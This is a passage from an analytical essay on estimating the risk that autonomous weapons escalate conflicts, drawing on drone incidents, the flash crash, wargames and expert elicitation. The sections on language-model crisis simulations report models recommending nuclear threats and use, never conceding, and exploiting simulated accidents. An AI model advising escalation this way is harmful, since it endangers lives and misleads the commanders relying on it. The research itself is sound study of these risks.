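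The incidents have continued. On 18 October 2026, a drone carrying explosives blew up in northern Lithuania. The Lithuanian government identified it as Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologised, suggesting that Russian jamming might have sent it off course. In November, NATO jets twice failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace on 20 November. A week later, Latvia sent up an interceptor drone against an intruder (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026), but its military did not establish where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed.

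None of these incidents led a NATO state to attack Russia or Ukraine. Two members requested formal consultations in September 2025, and the alliance sent more forces to its eastern border. After further violations in Poland and Romania, NATO convened its governing council in August 2026 and condemned the violations (NATO, 2026).

But NATO has gradually become more willing to shoot. In August 2026, its Baltic air patrols became an air defence mission that also covers drones and cruise missiles. After the October explosion, Lithuania opened talks with NATO about firing on targets without first identifying them by sight. B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) reports that by 1 December members were debating whether to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine and had not agreed. A forecast question that counts deaths within 30 days of an incident would miss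 this slower kind of escalation. Firing without visual identification also removes a check on mistakes. In 1983, Petrov disbelieved the computer partly because the satellite's picture showed no missiles.

These incidents have two weaknesses as evidence about autonomous weapons. Most long-range drones in this war fly to preprogrammed coordinates, and nobody has shown that any of the drones that crossed the border chose its own target. It is also often unclear whether a drone got lost or its owner sent it across to test the defences. If most of the Russian entries were deliberate, NATO's restraint is evidence about how it responds to provocation, not to accidents.

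Drones also featured in a conflict that did escalate. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan. Over the next three days, each side sent large numbers of drones across the border, and by 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases with missiles. They agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The drones did not start the conflict, since both governments had chosen to fight, but the drones may have provided an easy intermediate step between the first strikes and the attacks on air bases. Evidence that governments tolerate losing drones therefore does not show that they will use them with restraint.

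### The flash crash

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' joint report, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

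At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. Individual shares took longer, because many automated traders had withdrawn and left almost no buyers. Some shares sold for a cent. By about 3 p.m. most prices were close to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The Dow Jones average was down about 9 percent at its lowest and closed 3 percent down.

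Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to charges over large orders that he had placed and meant to cancel, but experts still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. It had several causes, including a nervous market and a crude selling program. The fast traders made the crash worse but did not start it.

Scharre uses the crash to ask whether armed machines could escalate in the same way. The analogy fits well in one respect, since each program responded to the others' reactions as new information, and this caused a collapse that nobody intended without any program having to malfunction. The uncrewed boats in the earlier flash war example would form a similar feedback loop, and testing each fleet separately would not reveal it.

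The flash crash is a poor analogy for how a flash war would end. The exchanges could halt all traders at once and later cancel the worst trades. Scharre points out that war has no such circuit breaker, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, so a flash war would be harder to stop and its damage harder to reverse.

In other respects, a conflict between autonomous weapons might be easier to stop than a flash crash. Scharre expects even an exchange of missiles between highly automated forces to last hours, because missiles and aircraft take time to travel, though cyberattacks could unfold in minutes. Boats within gun range of each other could do their damage in seconds, but commanders of fleets farther apart would have more time. If automated boats stopped firing when an exchange became unusually intense, the fighting would die down, whereas when automated traders stopped, prices fell further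 because there were no buyers.

The crash doesn't provide a rate that analysts could convert into a risk per encounter between armed boats. They could count how often trading programs cause sudden collapses, but the result would be a rate per day of trading, in a market where the same programs interact millions of times.

### Four rates that cannot be averaged

The cases that do yield counts give the following figures. "At most" marks the 95 percent upper bound for a record without the event.

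| Event | Number | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US conference on a possible missile threat, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | None led to a conference with the president | At most 2% |
| Soviet command centre receives a false alert order, mid-1970s | About 30 | 1 obeyed | About 3% |
| Patriot engagement in Iraq, 2003 | 11 | 2 were against friendly aircraft | 18% |
| Uncrewed aircraft enters a NATO state, September 2025 to September 2026 | 16 | None led to an attack on the state it came from | At most 17% |

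Averaging these rows would be meaningless because the first two concern how people check a machine, the third how often a machine is wrong when it fires, and the fourth what governments do afterwards. The cases seem to contradict one another mainly when people treat them as answers to the same question, and their lessons could all be true at once. Air defence errors suggest that automated weapons will keep hitting the wrong targets. Drone losses suggest that governments will usually tolerate such incidents, at least while nobody dies. The flash crash suggests that one error could become many before any government hears of it.

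A forecaster who multiplies these rates together also has to allow for tension. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, the Patriot batteries were part of an invasion, and the Iranian crew of 2020 was expecting an attack, while many of the examples of restraint come from calmer moments. Multiplying a wartime error rate by a peacetime retaliation rate describes a situation that would rarely occur and probably understates the risk in a crisis.

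### The cases that nobody remembers

Famous cases are a biased sample. Officers held 3,850 conferences about missile warnings in the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater studied, but most people who write about false alarms mention only two or three of them. The US warning command kept no records of false messages caused by its own computers and communications equipment until a famous failure led it to start in June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that there had been two or three a year.

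False alarms become famous when they nearly end in disaster, so the famous cases make false alarms look more dangerous than they usually are. These cases also cover only some of the routes to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) distinguishes 14 scenarios, only some of which involve false alarms.

Selection can also hide risk, because an error that contributes to a war is treated as part of that war's history and left off lists of accidents. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them with torpedoes, and fired at the radar contacts for hours. A historian at the US National Security Agency later concluded there had been no attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes within a day, and within the week Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. Johnson's government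 was already inclined to act, and a real attack two days earlier had made the report more believable. Even so, misread sensors helped widen a war, and lists of near misses seldom include the episode.

One such case can change an estimate considerably. Six of the mistaken firings described above involved two states: those by the Vincennes in 1988, Ukraine in 2001, Syria in 2018, Iran in 2020, India in 2022 and Russia in 2024. None led to fighting between the two states, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 12.5 percent chance of leading to fighting. Adding the Gulf of Tonkin as a seventh case raises that to 22 percent. If a search of military logs then found a hundred more mistaken firings that led to no fighting, the estimate would fall below 2 percent.

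## Can wargames and simulated crises stand in for the missing record?

In a wargame, people command imaginary forces in an imaginary crisis, and researchers record what they do. The game can include weapons that no state has yet used in peacetime, so researchers can watch two sides with autonomous weapons confront each other without waiting for a real crisis. Some researchers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the players. Both kinds of game can produce an escalation rate, such as the share of games that end in nuclear use, but turning that rate into a probability for real crises takes assumptions that nobody has tested.

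### What a game can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to study human judgement when information is poor and an opponent is pushing back. They think learning how and why players decide is as valuable as learning what they decide, which is why the discussion afterwards matters. Unlike someone answering a survey about a crisis, a player has to deal with the results of earlier moves.

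One game can be enough to show that a route to war exists, and it can influence policy even if nobody knows how often such games end that way. In 1983 the United States ran a wargame called Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled.

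Games can also suggest precautions. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop game about encounters with Chinese uncrewed aircraft and vessels, run by two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China rejects the rules or agrees to them and then breaks them. That advice could be sound whether the risk of escalation is 1 percent or 20 percent.

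### Why the share of games that escalate is not a probability

Suppose researchers play a game about a drone incident twenty times and ten of the games end in fighting. That 50 percent rate depends heavily on the scenario. Designers choose crises that could go either way, because nobody learns much from a game in which two governments only exchange protests. If a real crisis that tense came along once every twenty years, and each had a 50 percent chance of escalating, the chance of escalation would be 2.5 percent a year.

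The players also behave differently from real leaders. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that games give players a strong bias toward action "that runs contrary to reality". Players who have set aside a day for a game want something to happen, and their decisions don't kill anyone. Panda and Reddie add that wargames, like official nuclear doctrine, seem to overstate how willing leaders are to use nuclear weapons, though they call the evidence for this anecdotal.

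Even the equipment used in a wargame may affect its outcome. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, cite earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. One suggested reason is that the computer models left out the non-material costs of war. A game built for one purpose can also mislead when analysts reuse it for another. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against drawing conclusions about escalation control from games that simulate combat, because political questions require different information.

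A small number of games also gives an imprecise estimate. Ten escalations in twenty independent games are compatible with a true rate from 27 to 73 percent, and the games are not independent if the same players take part in more than one. League and Dawson found that most wargames described as analytic had too few control games and did not properly test whether their results could be due to chance.

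Games may still help with prediction, since Green's role-players forecast real decisions better than unaided experts did. But in those tests Green did not check whether the share of games with a given outcome matches how often that outcome occurs in reality.

### RAND's game at machine speed

The best-known game about autonomous weapons appears in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

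In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also calls mistaken attacks on friendly forces "inadvertent", so the finding may include accidental escalation. The study was about conventional war, which makes it more relevant to autonomous weapons than most of the nuclear literature.

RAND's study, which it calls exploratory, reports on a single wargame. One escalation in one game is very weak evidence of how often escalation happens, since it could have occurred even if the true chance were only 5 percent per game. The designers had also built the scenario to explore this danger. The game does support the claim that experienced people can end up in a flash war without meaning to, at least in a simulation.

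To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, a less famous finding that may be more useful to forecasters. Letting boats fire without approval strengthens a government's threat but also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Most estimates treat autonomy as a fixed property of a weapon. If governments increase autonomy during a crisis, errors will be concentrated in the periods when the other side is readiest to retaliate, and multiplying the average error rate by the average chance of retaliation will understate the risk.

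RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably have the most difficulty with human signals when the other side wants to de-escalate.

### Comparing two versions of the same crisis

The difference in escalation rates between two versions of a wargame is easier to trust than the rate in either one. If players are too eager to act, they are probably too eager in both versions, so comparing the rates cancels some of the bias.

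In Lin-Greenberg's wargames and surveys, the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. These studies varied what the injured side had lost, but when an autonomous weapon kills soldiers, the loss is the same as if a person had chosen the target. A game about autonomous weapons would therefore keep the deaths constant and tell some players that an officer had ordered the strike and others that software had picked the target by itself.

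CSIS, which had complained that claims about AI and escalation were untested, ran a series of wargames as an experiment. Each player had at least ten years of national security experience, and CSIS varied how much the players knew. People with that much experience are scarce, which limits what such experiments can detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the escalation rate from 40 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 games of each version, or 160 in total. If each game took six experts one day, the experiment would require about 960 days of experts' time.

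Survey experiments cost less per trial because every respondent counts as one. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) used them to test whether giving up control makes a threat more believable, an idea close to what RAND's players were doing. The idea goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two mountaineers roped together. A climber's threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die, but moving closer to the edge makes an accident more likely and may frighten the other climber into giving way. A leader who hands a launch decision to a computer does something similar, because fear of ruin won't stop the computer from carrying out the threat.

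Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help in certain ways. They were randomly assigned to see an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system, in effect a nuclear-armed autonomous weapon.

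Explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, were more believable than ambiguous ones and made people more willing to give in. The evidence that automating the threats made them more effective still was weaker. All three surveys provided some, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent" and say the advantage holds only in limited circumstances.

Compared with the ambiguous threat, automated threats made members of the public see the threatening country as more dangerous and support more military spending. That comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of mentioning nuclear weapons at all. The public also thought that an automated threat was more likely than a non-automated one to end in accidental nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz found no such significant difference among MPs, but the House of Commons has only 650 members, so a survey of them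 can easily miss a real effect.

The experiments concern nuclear coercion and do not estimate the probability of war. Respondents judged a few paragraphs at their own pace, without having to deal with allies. The results do suggest a reason why a government might automate a weapon despite knowing the danger, and a forecaster who expects caution to keep such weapons rare should take that into account. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the question of whether the same holds for conventional weapons to future research.

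### The first games between language models

Language models let researchers run many games without recruiting players. The early studies used systems that are now obsolete, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate language model described the consequences. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the starting scenario contained no conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that their prompts probably affected this behaviour and that the results did not strongly indicate how such systems would act in general.

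Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the scenario changed. Most later studies lack a human comparison, which helps show whether a high escalation rate comes from the scenario or from the models.

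### Did models use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games?

The most widely quoted figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

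On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reported that at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for something much milder, since signalling covers alerts and threats. Both versions have a basis in Payne's paper, which gives 95 percent in one passage as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling and in another as the share with "tactical nuclear use".

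The second claim depends on how Payne defined use. Each option had a numerical value that the models couldn't see, and Payne counted any option valued at 450 or above as tactical use, even though some options above 450 are only threats.

| Option | Hidden value | Is it a nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat against the opponent's forces | 350 | No |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 | Yes |
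| Nuclear attack on a base in the opponent's homeland | 575 | Yes |
| Several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 | Yes |
| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 | No |
| Final warning before a strategic strike | 950 | No |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1000 | Yes |

A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would therefore count as having used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne mentions that three times in the tournament, a side made a strategic threat when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and neither side used one later, nuclear attacks took place in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent. That is still very high, but the 95 percent figure is better read as the share of games that reached 450 or above.

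The 95 percent figure counts a game if either side chose an action at 450 or above, so the rates for individual models are lower. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The share of decisions is much lower still. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model chose such an action and the game then continued. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 decisions, or 11 percent.

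With 21 games, chance alone leaves a range of about 76 to 99.9 percent around the headline figure. That range applies only to these three models playing these scenarios under these rules. Payne expected newer models to replace them soon, and they have.

### What the rules rewarded

After each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Strategic threats earned their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models received descriptions of the actions instead of their values, but they also had information on which side was gaining territory.

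In Payne's 21 games, no model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than giving way. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is the scoring, because a side that made concessions while its opponent advanced would lose territory faster.

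The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that an enemy nuclear strike was coming and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. If deadlines made no difference and the results were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about 3 times in 1,000. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could be responsible.

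The program simulated accidents by giving any nuclear-level action a model chose, including signalling, a 5 to 15 percent chance of being replaced with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games, but this is not evidence of real accident rates because Payne chose the odds. The models' reactions are more informative. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised a lesser choice to that level, while Gemini chose it deliberately once. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more reckless than they were. People might do the same, which would make a real malfunction harder to explain away.

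League and Dawson ran a similar game with different rules and at first got a very different result. Two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the models set their own goals and could write any move they liked. They avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when one side was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

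They suspect that a game's objectives drive escalation more than any disposition in the model. Panda and Reddie favour another explanation, that models learn from a strategic literature that covers threats and resolve at length but has little on how to back down or accept defeat. Both explanations could be right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they can't say which change mattered. But their result shows how much the choice of rules can change the escalation rate.

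### 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, omitted the back-and-forth of a game so that they could collect many more responses. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Jensen and colleagues varied which country a model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

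In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers with either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

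Part of the contrast with Payne's tournament comes from the number of decisions in each game. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the contrast has to come from other differences, such as the scoring, the deadlines, the escalating exchanges and the particular models. The choice of model can't explain all of it, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, yet crossed Payne's threshold every time it faced a deadline. An estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons will therefore be close to 0 or close to 100 percent, depending on the test.

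Models also gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, but position had only a small effect, so most of the variation has another source. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how a model tends to respond. Consistency also does not imply restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often.

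The country a model advised affected how often it chose nuclear options more than the added pressure did. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Some of the variation between countries may be reasonable because their real nuclear doctrines differ, but the benchmark has no correct answers to check against.

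Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added to see whether the menu of options had distorted the results. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four subjects in the benchmark, most of the alternatives they proposed were close to a listed option, with conditions attached. But a real adviser could also suggest consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for better information, and the menu offered none of these. The benchmark also has no human baseline, and all of these models would look restrained if experts chose a nuclear threat in 30 percent of the same scenarios.

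### What kind of machine the results describe

In these studies, a language model reads a description of a crisis and chooses what a country should do. The software in an autonomous weapon instead compares sensor data with the kinds of target it is supposed to attack and fires if its rules are satisfied, without taking into account political concerns such as looking weak to allies. It fails because of glare, jamming or an unfamiliar hull, none of which appear in a text prompt.

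Payne's simulated crises also unfold too slowly to represent a flash war. The models produced about 780,000 words, or roughly 2,400 per turn, whereas two armed boats in such a war would exchange fire within seconds. The closest counterpart would be a simulation that ran the control software of two rival fleets against each other, but rivals have strong reasons to keep that software secret.

A prompted model also differs from a government, which has factions, advisers who disagree and leaders who may die in the war. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because such games provide data on language models and not on the human behaviour behind wars. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Payne himself writes that nobody is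 proposing to hand those decisions to language models.

The results apply best to software that advises commanders. When a staff officer asks a model for options, it may suggest a nuclear threat on one run and a diplomatic note on the next. Such advice could influence a late step on the way to war, a government's response to an attack by an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't affect how often the weapon attacks the wrong target.

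### The case for simulating crises anyway

Defenders of these studies reply that there is no other direct evidence of how machines choose in a crisis. Payne points out that earlier writers could only theorise about it. A simulation records the model's choice and its stated reasons, and researchers can run it thousands of times while changing one detail, which is impossible with historical crises. Payne suggests that the historical record may also make human leaders look better than they are, because every nuclear crisis available to study ended without nuclear use.

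They can also point to some agreement with human games. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, draws similar conclusions from tabletop exercises and from simulations with models: nuclear use is most plausible when the stakes are critical but the state's survival is not at risk. This agreement is weaker evidence because the models learned from the same strategic literature that shapes the people who design and play tabletop exercises. The commentary also describes decisive victories as rare and stalemates as common, whereas 86 percent of games in Payne's tournament ended in a knockout, as one would expect under rules that award a win for getting far enough ahead.

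The case for simulation is strongest when the system tested is the one somebody intends to use. If a defence ministry plans to give its staff a particular model with particular instructions and documents, it can first run that exact system through a thousand simulated crises. Unstable answers are then a defect in the product, regardless of what they imply about war. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing such complete systems separately because they may behave differently from the underlying model.

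### Using a game to adjust a base rate

A forecaster could use history to estimate the level of risk and a wargame only to estimate how autonomy changes it. Suppose, as before, that 5 percent of comparable incidents with crewed weapons escalated. Suppose also that players in a wargame escalate in 40 percent of games when an officer ordered the attack and in 60 percent when software chose the target.

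The forecaster still has to decide how to apply the difference found in the game to the real world. In the game, autonomy made escalation one and a half times as likely, which is the same as multiplying its odds by 2.25 or adding 20 percentage points to its probability. If the real-world probability without autonomy is 5 percent, these three measures raise it to 7.5, 10.6 and 25 percent respectively. The forecaster can't tell from the game which of these is right.

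Researchers could use past incidents to test whether wargames get the ratio between two escalation rates about right, even when they exaggerate both rates. They could disguise several pairs of real incidents that differed in one important respect, such as whether anybody died, and have people play them. If the ratios were about right, there would be some reason to use the games' ratio for autonomous weapons too. Players might recognise the incidents, as experts sometimes did in Green and Armstrong's tests, and language models have probably read about most of them. Little-known incidents would make the fairest test, but the record of many of them is too thin to write a realistic scenario.

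## Can the risk be extrapolated from what AI systems can do?

Developers and outside testers run many tests on every new AI model, so forecasters have far more data on what AI can do than on wars or wargames. Extrapolation uses those test results to estimate the risk that autonomous weapons start or widen a war. Forecasters have to connect test performance to how many weapons armed forces deploy, how reliably the weapons work in the field, how often they meet another state's forces where a mistake is possible, and how governments respond to a mistaken attack.

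The expected number of escalations a year is *N* × *e* × *q* × *r*, where *N* is the number of weapons deployed, *e* is the number of dangerous encounters per weapon per year, *q* is the chance that an encounter leads to a mistaken attack, and *r* is the chance that a mistaken attack escalates. Capability affects this number only through the four inputs, so extrapolating from capability requires an estimate of its effect on them.

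There is data on some of the links, including adoption. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to attack targets without an operator's involvement. They say the number has grown substantially since. But the survey counted types of weapon, so it gives little indication of how many of each exist or how often they are switched on.

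| Link | Best available data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Benchmark scores for each new model | Most tests are of general-purpose models, not weapons |
| Military adoption | Counts of weapon types, wrecked drones from Ukraine | Numbers in service and how forces use them |
| Reliability in the field | Crash reports from self-driving cars | Militaries rarely share failures |
| Dangerous encounters | Drones that crossed NATO borders | No count for weapons that choose their own targets |
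| Government response | Past shootdowns and mistaken attacks | No known peacetime attack by an autonomous weapon |

### Asking experts what a test score means

The most developed way to convert a test score into a probability is to ask experts for an estimate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this in March 2025 for a cyberattack. Nobody seems to have published a similar study for autonomous weapons.

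In their scenario, criminals send targeted emails to a large American company, install malware on its systems and then steal or extort money. The study covered only one step, in which criminals whose emails have worked try to develop and deploy the malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success at this step at 25 percent for criminals without help from AI.

Murray and colleagues measured capability with Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench rates each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five puzzles, ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the experts, for each one, how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest puzzle their AI model could solve. Under the IDEA protocol, the experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to answer alone, discuss and answer again.

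The answers implied that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to 30–35 percent. A model that could solve every task in Cybench would raise it to 40–65 percent.

These figures come from very few people. Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, seven answered every question, and two people's answers were discarded because of a misunderstanding. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The organisers had also given everyone the 25 percent figure at the start, which was useful information but also an anchor for their estimates.

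The split between the organisers' two groups of experts is more interesting than the averages. For a puzzle that took the fastest team about two hours, the final answers in one group were 32, 40 and 45 percent, while both remaining members of the other group said 30. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that competition puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. Since both groups had seen the same puzzles, Murray and colleagues conclude that building more of them won't settle the disagreement. Engineers could disagree in the same way about whether software that identifies ships well in photographs would avoid attacking a fishing boat at dusk.

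### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a full six-step method. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into inputs, and estimates what those inputs would be without AI. The analyst then picks measurable indicators of AI capability and asks experts how the inputs would change as the indicators rise. Finally, the analyst combines the estimates in a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges.

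In a small test of the estimates without AI, they altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that people in that field know roughly what the numbers should be. A naval officer probably would not notice an altered error rate for armed autonomous boats, because hardly anyone has seen a real error rate for them.

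*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to nine attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten inputs at five levels of capability. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five different security experts.

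The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Two of the four inputs for autonomous weapons, the number deployed and the number of encounters, are quantities, so a panel would probably disagree most about those.

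For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human experts', but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70 percent lower gives a product 97 percent lower. Some of the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were more than ten times the model's.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The decrease was also partly an artefact, because some of the original ranges had long tails that raised their averages, and the language model replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. A reader who saw only the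 totals would conclude that AI makes espionage less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Two fleets of armed boats

The six steps also apply to the earlier example of two rival navies whose armed uncrewed boats patrol the same strait in peacetime. The outcome to estimate is a mistaken attack followed by fighting that kills at least 100 people within 30 days.

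| Step | For the boats | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a scenario | Two navies, one strait, no war | Nothing, but other scenarios need their own models |
| Break it into inputs | Boats, encounters, mistakes, responses | A way to include rapid exchanges of fire between boats |
| Estimate the inputs without AI | The same patrols with crewed boats | Navies' logs of close encounters and mistaken firings |
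| Pick an indicator | How well software tells an attacker from a harmless vessel in glare, jamming and heavy traffic | A standard public test with tasks ranked by difficulty |
| Ask experts how inputs change | Engineers on mistakes, officers on deployment, diplomats on responses | Evidence that links test scores to behaviour at sea |
| Combine the estimates | Multiply and simulate | A measure of how far tension raises several inputs together |

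The numbers in this example are invented. Each navy has 40 boats, and each boat in the first fleet has 50 close encounters a year with boats from the second, for a total of 2,000. If one in 10,000 encounters leads to a mistaken attack, there will be one such attack every five years on average. If 5 percent of these attacks escalate, the risk of escalation is 1 percent a year. If crewed boats made such a mistake in only one in 50,000 encounters, the risk would be 0.2 percent a year, so autonomy adds 0.8 percentage points. If crews made mistakes as often as the software, autonomy would add no risk.

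Testing could in principle supply the error rate, but by the 3/*n* shortcut, a navy would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. These fleets would take 15 years to accumulate that many.

A flash war is harder to fit into the method because it has no counterpart among crewed boats. Its rate without autonomy is zero, and zero multiplied by any increase is still zero. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty with unskilled hackers who attack a uranium plant. If nobody does this today, the analyst has to choose the number of attackers and attempts directly instead of estimating how much AI changes them.

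### Trends in capability that did not last

Forecasters also need to know how capable AI will be in the year they are forecasting. This link has the most data, but it has still been hard to predict.

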